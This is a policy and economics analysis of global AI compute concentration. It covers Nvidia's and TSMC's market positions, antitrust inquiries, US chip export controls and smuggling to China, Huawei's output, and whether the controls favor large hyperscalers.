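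If Nvidia supplies 61% of new compute, a 13-point fall in the hyperscalers' share of its sales lowers their share of all new compute by about 8 points. But the October 2025 quarter may have been unusual. The fall between the July quarters was only 4 points, which would lower the hyperscalers' share of new compute by about 2.5 points. We also can't tell from these figures how much of the fall is due to Nvidia's choices and how much to differences in demand.

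Wider ownership doesn't necessarily give small users more access. SemiAnalysis reports that few neoclouds still offer one-year rentals, and that some demand up to the whole contract price in advance. These prepayments can cover the cost of the entire cluster before it opens, and they favor tenants with plenty of cash.

### Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

Competition authorities in France, the United States and China have investigated Nvidia. French officials searched its offices in September 2023, and the press reported the following summer that they were preparing charges. In 2024 the US Justice Department took the lead on an inquiry that reportedly examined whether Nvidia penalized customers for buying rival chips. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it won on merit.

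China's market regulator went further in September 2025, when it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's antimonopoly law and said it would continue its investigation. The case concerns conditions that China attached to Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. By autumn 2025, none of the three inquiries had led to a publicly announced fine or an order to change how Nvidia sells AI chips.

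A large market share isn't in itself illegal in the United States. The government would have to prove that Nvidia gained or kept its position by excluding competitors, for example by tying deliveries to exclusive use of its products. Customers' unspoken fear of losing their place in the queue would be much harder to prove than a written condition.

Authorities have to prove less under merger law, because they can act against likely future harm. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing AI models, may give them a chance to do so. They could examine whether Nvidia would make the site work better with its own chips than with others. Blocking the purchase would not reduce Nvidia's current share of chip sales.

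Courts can punish foreign suppliers for fixing prices, so Akimitsu overstates the case in arguing that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated layers at all because they are in foreign or state hands. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty to fixing memory prices in the United States and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. But courts can't create a second TSMC. If Nvidia had to stop favoring loyal customers, AMD might win more orders, but it would also have TSMC make the chips.

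### How soon the dependence could ease

Large AI developers can already reduce their dependence on Nvidia, and several are doing so. Reducing dependence on TSMC will take longer. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected that TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for the next two years, because it lacks factory space for more machines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

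In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. It said the new money would pay for four more factories for processes of 2 nanometers and below, with no fixed timetable because the pace depends on demand. These factories will reduce dependence on Taiwan but won't change TSMC's market share. Processors made in Arizona must still be packaged to become finished AI chips, so some dependence on Taiwan will remain until enough packaging capacity exists elsewhere.

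Samsung and Intel could become real alternatives to TSMC. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, although Tesla is also using TSMC for both. They also report that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-center supply chain. The US government backs Intel, which gives American companies a political reason to order from it. Both companies still trail TSMC technically, but a customer that can't get TSMC wafers may accept a somewhat worse process.

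Even rapid growth at Samsung and Intel would take time to change the concentration index. Suppose the world's leading-edge capacity doubles from 100 units to 200, and TSMC's share falls from 90% to 70%. TSMC's output would rise from 90 units to 140, while its rivals' would have to rise sixfold, from 10 to 60. If a single rival supplied all 60, the index would still be:

70² + 30² = 5,800

China is building a supply chain that doesn't depend on Nvidia or TSMC. Huawei designs the leading Chinese chips, and SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes them without EUV machines, which it can't buy from ASML. Huawei's estimated 2025 sales of 530,000 H100 equivalents were about a quarter of Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

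Memory may limit Huawei as much as processors do. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American rules banned such sales. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks per chip, so that would be enough for 875,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei sold in 2025. Further growth depends on Chinese memory makers, smuggling or a change in the rules. For now, Chinese production can reduce China's own dependence but leaves little for buyers elsewhere.

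None of the alternatives outside China would reduce dependence on ASML, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use its EUV machines. If the three companies split leading-edge manufacturing equally, the concentration index for foundries would fall to 3,333, but the index for EUV machines would stay at 10,000.

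## Whether export controls reduce the number of states with frontier compute

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on American designs, software or machinery. This lets the US government decide who may buy one, even when a factory in Taiwan makes it for a customer in Malaysia. It has used this power since 2022, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. The controls have very likely reduced the number of states with frontier compute by keeping China from acquiring it. They may also have kept the Gulf states from acquiring it, but for most countries other obstacles matter more.

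### What the United States has restricted since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a license for any AI chip sent to China that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The same rules covered chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has slower links. In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on link speed, so the H800 needed a license too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the new rule kept the China-wide license requirement and extended licensing to more countries. The rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

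The most ambitious rule came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI diffusion rule extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and the UK, could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other embargoed states remained barred. Each country in between, from Poland to India, had a cap of 790 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP) for 2025 through 2027. An H100 has about 15,800 units:

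790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

US policy toward China has changed direction several times. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the Commerce Department required a license for them in April 2025. The United States allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted imports. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put this into effect on January 15. It replaced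 a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The computing power exported also can't exceed half of the computing power shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a license to buy advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reports that some with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Blackwell chips without one. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such purchases still required a license. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces that requirement to the 2023 rule.

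Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal until BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of TPP at one data center or several linked ones:

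12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also formally rescinds the diffusion rule and restores the older license requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states and Vietnam. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American companies can still send chips to their own operations in those countries.

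Congress may go further. The House has passed a separate bill on remote access (International Business Times, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, 2026), and in early December lawmakers were weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

### Which states the controls hold back

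The table groups states that lack or may lack frontier compute by how the current rules treat them. The last column is a judgment about the next few years.

| States | Main obstacle | Frontier compute without controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Free to buy: EU members, UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia | Slow construction, few large developers | No change |
| License needed: UAE, Saudi Arabia | Licenses, need for foreign tenants | Possibly, and sooner |
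| License needed since November 2026: Malaysia, Brazil and three others | Few large buyers of their own | Unlikely |
| Barred: Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Money, other sanctions | Unlikely |
| Barred: China | Chips | Very likely |

Export controls can't explain why countries that can buy chips freely have so little compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found no large, publicly known cluster of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. All of Europe's major reported AI data centers combined seemed to have less computing power than the Indiana campus Amazon runs for Anthropic.

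One study modeled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. A one-year delay would cost an American site $543 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks $338 million. Chips make up most of the budget and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference. Projects take about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, and Germany is the slowest of the ten.

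Europe's public program has the same problem. In June 2025, the month the first Nvidia racks reached Abilene, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories, but a year later nobody had started building one.

The model explains where companies put data centers better than it explains why Europe has no developer as large as OpenAI. At Abilene's capital cost per H100e, 600,000 H100e would cost about $18 billion. A developer needs customers or investors willing to pay for that, and American companies have attracted most of both.

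Licensing matters more in the Gulf, which has money and energy and builds quickly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or about 87,500 H100e. HUMAIN would need more than twenty times as much to fill its eleven planned data centers. Washington can therefore slow or stop both countries' buildouts, but so far it has mostly attached security conditions to the chips rather than refusing to license them. Without licensing, the Gulf states would probably add compute faster, but they would still need American tenants to use much of it.

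The diffusion rule would have affected many more countries. Its cap of 50,000 H100s is a twentieth of the looser threshold used above for a state with large-scale compute, which is one million. No country in the middle tier could have come close to that threshold by the end of 2027 except through companies that the US government had approved.

American controls may have increased the amount of compute in some of the countries that BIS added in November. Chinese companies that couldn't import chips rented them in Southeast Asia, which gave data centers there customers they would otherwise have lacked. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, cites a South China Morning Post report that puts Chinese companies' remote access to foreign compute at about 1 million H100e in 2026. If none of that compute is in the United States, it equals about an eighth of the roughly 8 million H100e that countries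 other than the United States and China may have by the end of the year. The new rule puts this business at risk. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Most of the barred states couldn't afford frontier compute even without export controls. A million H100 equivalents would cost about $31 billion, roughly the size of North Korea's economy. Russia is much richer, but war spending and financial sanctions would limit how much compute it could build even if it could buy chips. China is the only barred state that clearly has the money, electricity and AI developers.

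### How China gets its compute

China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 despite the controls, and the table shows roughly where they came from.

| Source | H100e by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought officially since 2022 | about 400,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024–2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chinese-designed chips | 650,000 to 800,000 |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's estimates. The third is the remainder of Epoch AI's totals for legal imports and domestic production, and those totals differ slightly between its publications. Smuggling probably brought in more compute than official sales, but at the low end of the range it would have brought in less.

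#### Smuggling

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the 2023 rule. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. By mid-2024, The Information had interviewed members of eight separate networks, each with evidence of a deal worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

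Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with public allegations, which cover about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, are missing from the data centers of the Singaporean company Megaspeed.

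Some of these chips may never have reached China. A simplified version of Epoch AI's method might count three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest:

141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

Epoch AI takes off about another 20% for inaccurate reports and assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light:

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 611,000 H100e

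Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 from this evidence. The estimate depends most on the detection rate. If 80% of smuggling came to light, the simplified total would be 191,000, and if only 10% did, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

A second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gives about 700,000, but the evidence for it is also thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

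SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would be about 1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, which provide 690 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.8 million if they were all GB200s, which provide 1,210. The figure dates from December 2026, so it may include a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover.

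#### Renting abroad

Before the November rule, Chinese companies' rented compute abroad was projected to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. International Business Times reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to sign contracts before the rules changed. Nvidia had also begun to limit such rentals by setting its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

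The rule's threshold is only 760 H100s, so it covers almost any cluster useful for training a large model. How much rented compute China loses will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and whether it can identify a data center's real customers. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move their training to China and keep running finished models abroad.

#### Making chips at home

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Most are much slower than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output.

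Memory is the main limit. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 430,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and another 80,000 depend on newly smuggled memory. Half of the total probably use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in volume. That leaves about 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without its stock of TSMC processors, but it forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them.

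### How much the controls cost China

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has a capacity of 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the computers in each building could use by counting and measuring its cooling equipment in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale about four months before the building opened. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

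Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. Dividing both figures by the site's compute allows a comparison with Abilene.

| | Horinger | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| H100e per megawatt | about 480 | 864 |
| Capital cost per H100e | about $79,000 | about $31,000 |

A Chinese owner who uses Huawei's chips therefore needs about 1.8 times as much electricity and 2.6 times as much money for the same peak speed. Official imports were expensive too. Chinese customers' $18 billion of H20s provided about 220,000 H100e, or $82,000 each, compared with about $29,000 for a real H100. (The H20's good memory makes it more useful for running models than this suggests.)

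The extra cost can decide whether a company has frontier compute. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. If all of it went to AI data centers, it would buy about 1.7 million H100e at Abilene's cost per H100e but only 670,000 at Horinger's, slightly more than the 615,000 that SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. It is uncertain whether any Chinese developer has passed SpaceXAI's level under the controls. Without them, at least one probably could have done so easily, and at least two states would then have a developer on that scale.

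#### Are chips really what China lacks?

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total data-center capacity, for all kinds of computing, at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China has about 43% as much data-center capacity as the United States but only about 14% as much AI compute. This doesn't prove that export controls caused the difference. Europe, the Middle East and Africa have about 14 gigawatts and also have little AI compute, even though most of Europe can buy chips freely.

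Prices are better evidence of whether export controls limit China's supply of chips. Smuggled chips can sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Buyers would not pay that if they could easily get the same chips legally, so Chinese customers want more Nvidia chips than they can get. Europe has no such black market.

Chinese developers describe the same shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The complaint is believable,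 even though developers would benefit if the controls were lifted, because they are willing to pay smugglers' prices.

Part of the gap is voluntary, because Beijing itself restricted the H20. The H200 could make a much larger difference. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that favors keeping the controls, McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would exceed China's domestic output until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips would more than double the compute China had at the end of 2025.

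#### China's share with and without controls

Before the October 2023 rule, China and a few other affected destinations provided 20–25% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If Chinese customers had kept buying 20% of Nvidia's chips, they would have had about 2.6 million of the 13 million H100e of Nvidia compute sold by the end of 2025. Chinese-designed chips would have added something between nothing and the 800,000 H100e they provide now. The supply of Nvidia chips was limited, so these purchases would mostly have come at other buyers' expense:

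2.6 million ÷ 20 million = 13%

3.4 million ÷ 20 million = 17%

China's actual share is about 10%, so by this estimate the controls lowered it by 3 to 7 percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because American companies' spending after ChatGPT's release would have reduced China's share of Nvidia's sales anyway.

The effect is probably growing. If Huawei added 880,000 H100e to China's stock in 2026 and smugglers brought in another 480,000, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, China would have about 3.4 million at the end of the year, or 7–8% of a world total of 45 million. Epoch AI's Huawei study projects that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100e in 2026, which would put the world total at 55 million or more and China's share near 6%. Official H200 imports and sales by smaller Chinese designers would raise China's total and share.

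### Whether the controls are creating a second supplier

Controls on finished chips give Huawei customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. Developers who can't get Western chips have to make Chinese ones work, and in doing so they find the bugs and help fund the next generation of chips. Once the software is good enough, Huawei could sell complete systems to countries that the United States won't supply, which could increase the number of states with large amounts of compute.

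Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train new ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If each chip matched Huawei's 910C, which is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, the cluster would have had the computing power of about 38,000 H100s. That is enough to train a large model, but only about 6% of what SpaceXAI used.

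It is hard to know how much of China's progress in chipmaking the controls caused. The Chinese government set up its state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and it encourages companies to buy Chinese chips even when American ones are available. The controls made that policy more urgent and gave private companies their own reason to follow it.

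The American controls on chipmaking machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's processors to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggled memory amounted to ten times China's entire domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

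Some of these limits are easing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's chips will do more and more with each gigabyte, so slow processors will replace scarce memory as Huawei's main problem. Huawei plans to overcome this by stacking layers of circuits, but it doesn't expect to do so in its AI chips until 2030.

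Huawei has put off the worldwide launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A foreign government that wanted a million H100e would need more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. If Huawei doubled its output every year, it would make about 3.5 million H100e in 2028 and could export a million. But at current growth rates the world would have well over 200 million H100e by then, so a million would be less than half a percent of the total. A second supply chain could give more states useful compute by the end of the decade, but probably not enough to train a leading model.

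On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. If the final rules cover the technology in Huawei's large clusters, a country that bought from Huawei to avoid American licensing might need a Chinese license instead.

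## Whether export controls concentrate compute in fewer domestic firms

Export controls have probably kept China's share of the world's AI compute 3 to 7 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. Most of the chips that China didn't get went to other buyers, mainly American ones, so the controls have very likely raised the five hyperscalers' share of the world total. But Nvidia's sales suggest that the controls haven't made compute outside China more concentrated.

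### How a smaller Chinese share affects everyone else's

At the end of 2025 the hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute, China had about 10%, and everyone else had 19%. Suppose that without export controls China would have had 20%, and that every other holder's share would have been smaller in the same proportion. The hyperscalers' share of the world total would then have been:

71% × (80 ÷ 90) ≈ 63%

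Their share of the compute outside China would have been the same as it is now:

with controls: 71 ÷ 90 ≈ 79%

without controls: 63 ÷ 80 ≈ 79%

In this example, the controls raise the hyperscalers' share of the world total by 8 percentage points but don't change their share outside China. The 63% matches the share they owned in early 2024 only by coincidence. The controls were already in force by then, so the example doesn't explain the rise in their share since.

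A Chinese share of 20% is higher than the evidence supports. With the 13–17% estimated in the previous section, the hyperscalers would have had 65–69% of the world total, so the controls would have added only 2 to 6 percentage points to their share.

The example assumes a fixed supply of chips, but a larger supply gives the same percentages. If the world had made 12.5% more compute and China had bought all of the increase, China would have 4.5 million of 22.5 million H100e, or 20%. The hyperscalers would still have 14.2 million, or 63% of the total, whereas with a fixed supply they would have only 12.6 million. The controls therefore increased the hyperscalers' fleets only to the extent that American and Chinese buyers were competing for the same chips.

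Chinese customers and other buyers were competing for some of the same chips, but export controls also reduced the world's total compute. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which use the same silicon as H100s but count as only 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If Nvidia had sold those chips at full speed, the world would have had about 1.25 million more H100e, an increase of 6%, without using any more of TSMC's capacity.

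The assumption that matters most is that all other holders gained in proportion. Let *f* be the part of the redirected compute that went to hyperscalers. If China would have had 20%, the hyperscalers' share outside China without controls would have been:

(71 − 10*f*) ÷ 80

| Part of redirected compute that went to hyperscalers | Their world share without controls | Their share outside China without controls | Effect of controls outside China |
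|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 76% | +3 points |
| 79% (in proportion) | 63% | 79% | none |
| 60% | 65% | 81% | −2 points |

Even if hyperscalers got every redirected chip, the controls raised their share of compute outside China by less than 3 percentage points. The last row is probably closer to the truth, because the redirected chips were mostly Nvidia's and hyperscalers own only about 60% of Nvidia compute. Their share of all compute outside China is higher, at 79%, because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. If TSMC used some of the freed capacity to make TPUs instead, hyperscalers' share of the redirected compute would be higher.

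### Who bought the chips that China didn't

Few finished H20s were sold outside China. Epoch AI notes only one such sale, for about $500 million. At $12,200 each, that is about 41,000 chips, or the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s. Redirection of supply has to happen earlier, when Nvidia decides which chips to make with its silicon, packaging and memory.

The sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 offers a rough test of who benefited. Large cloud providers accounted for just under 50% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended that month, most of which came before the halt. H20s had brought in about 12% of data-center revenue over the previous fiscal year. If those sales had disappeared and everyone else's purchases had kept their proportions, the large cloud providers' share in the next quarter would have been:

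49% ÷ (1 − 0.12) ≈ 56%

Nvidia put it at about 50%, so other customers outside China must have increased their purchases faster than the large cloud providers. Meta is one of those customers, but its share would have had to rise from about 12% to 19% in one quarter to account for the whole difference. Neoclouds and other smaller buyers probably took much of the supply. Nvidia's rounding makes the size of the shift uncertain.

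Data from later quarters also weaken the case that controls favor hyperscalers. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 22% from the previous quarter, and Nvidia said customers other than hyperscalers led the growth. Hyperscalers' share was slightly over 50%, down from roughly 69% implied for the October quarter. The rules on China were largely the same in both quarters, so either something else caused the fall or Nvidia changed how it defined the category.

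Smaller buyers kept gaining on hyperscalers, which accounted for only about 44% of the roughly $56 billion rise in Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue over the year to October 2026. One reason is Nvidia's support for neoclouds, which also gives Nvidia a motive to offer them any chips it can't sell in China.

### Approval schemes that reward size

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have made it easier for approved companies to build data centers abroad. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule split "validated end user" status, an existing approval for data-center operators, into universal and national versions. Universal status was open to companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies, if they met strict security standards.

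A company with universal status could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one country outside that group, and no more than 25% in all such countries combined, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

Percentage limits let larger companies build more in each country. At the end of 2025, for example, Microsoft could have put about 224,000 H100e in India, and CoreWeave about 60,000. All of India's unapproved buyers together could have imported only 50,000 by the end of 2027. For a company with fewer than about 24,000 H100e, the 7% limit would have allowed less than the roughly 1,700 advanced chips that anyone could order without a license.

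The rule also gave smaller and foreign companies some help. Orders below the 1,700-chip limit, which would have met the needs of most universities and research groups, didn't count against a country's cap. National status let companies from most other countries buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, so a well-funded Indian or Emirati company could have built more in its own country than Microsoft could. The companies with the most to lose were neoclouds too small to benefit from a percentage limit but too large to rely on small orders.

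The rule cannot explain the rise in the hyperscalers' share, because the Commerce Department never enforced it. At most, companies may have changed their plans during the four months when they expected it to take effect.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives American owners a narrower advantage, because it exempts their operations in Southeast Asia and Brazil from the new license requirement. The exemption helps hyperscalers that already have data centers there, but it also helps any American neocloud that wants to build one.

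### Fixed compliance costs

Screening customers, tracking chips and applying for licenses cost a small company more per chip than a large one. Suppose a compliance program costs at least $2 million a year. For a cloud company with 1,000 H100s, worth about $29 million, that minimum is about 7% of the value of its chips. A company with a million H100s could spend fifty times as much, and the cost would be only about 0.3% of the value of its chips.

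The requirements have increased since the November rule. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use software that verifies where their chips are. The software is free, so the main burdens are staff time and delays. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". The company didn't yet know whether this would reduce its business.

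Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. Faisal links the checks to export controls, but they would also help Nvidia keep scarce chips from sitting idle. A neocloud with one delayed site could lose its whole allocation, while a hyperscaler could usually send the chips to another building.

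Compliance costs are unlikely to have much effect on the top-five share. They fall most heavily on very small companies, which own little compute, and on business outside the United States. A neocloud that serves American customers from a data center in Texas needs no export license. In Southeast Asia, however, these costs could determine whether local cloud companies survive.

### Foreign customers who rent instead of buying

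When a foreign company can't buy chips, it may rent them from an American cloud company, and the chips then count as the cloud company's in ownership figures. Oracle is the clearest case. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among Oracle's AI customers, and reports suggest that the data centers Oracle uses for Chinese companies are outside China. Without export controls, ByteDance might have bought some of the chips it rents.

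Hyperscalers get only part of this business. *Jensen Huang's affair will shut back-door trade of AI chips to China* (Sier, 2026) describes a "sprawling network" of data centers and specialist cloud companies in Southeast Asia that serve Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The controls created demand for these companies too, which would make compute ownership outside China less concentrated.

The compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is about 2% of the world total expected at the end of 2026, too little to change worldwide concentration much. Even if hyperscalers owned all of it and the Chinese tenants would otherwise have bought every chip, renting would add only about 2 percentage points to the hyperscalers' share.

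New limits on renting could help the hyperscalers relative to the specialists. One source in Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, expected Nvidia's 51% threshold for non-Chinese customers to "definitely hurt business". A small cloud company set up to serve Chinese tenants would have to find many new customers to meet the threshold, whereas a large American cloud with customers worldwide would meet it easily.

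Customers from other countries also rent from American clouds, but export controls are seldom the reason. Companies in Germany and Japan can buy Nvidia's chips freely and still rent a lot of compute from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Giving American buyers priority

The GAIN AI Act would have made redirecting chips a legal requirement. Its sponsors wanted to help American "small businesses, start-ups, and universities" get advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The Senate passed a version on October 9, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill.

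The House text, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required a license for chip sales to China and other countries of concern. To get one, a seller would first have to advertise the chips to American buyers for at least 15 days. Any American who asked for some of them on the same terms, and took real steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days, would have priority over the foreign customer. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips and didn't expect the export to cause one over the next 12 months.

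The backlog condition would have counted any formal order that the seller couldn't fill within its normal delivery time, whoever placed it. During a shortage, one hyperscaler's unfilled order for a comparable chip could therefore have blocked an export to China, even if no startup or university wanted the chips.

Small buyers would have had priority over Chinese companies but not over hyperscalers. The bill specifically avoided giving officials any power to choose among American buyers, so Nvidia would have kept that choice. For a university that wanted 100 chips, the only practical gain might have been the right to buy any quantity on the advertised terms.

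Another provision would have exempted "trusted United States persons" from licenses for chips they own and control abroad, except in countries of concern. Such a company could not put most of its compute abroad, so the amount it could export would again depend on how much it had in the United States. It would also need annual audits or attestations, and owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of it.

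The lobbying fits the idea that large buyers expected to gain. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft as a supporter and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association as opponents. But Nvidia also had a simpler reason to object, since the bill would have made selling to China harder.

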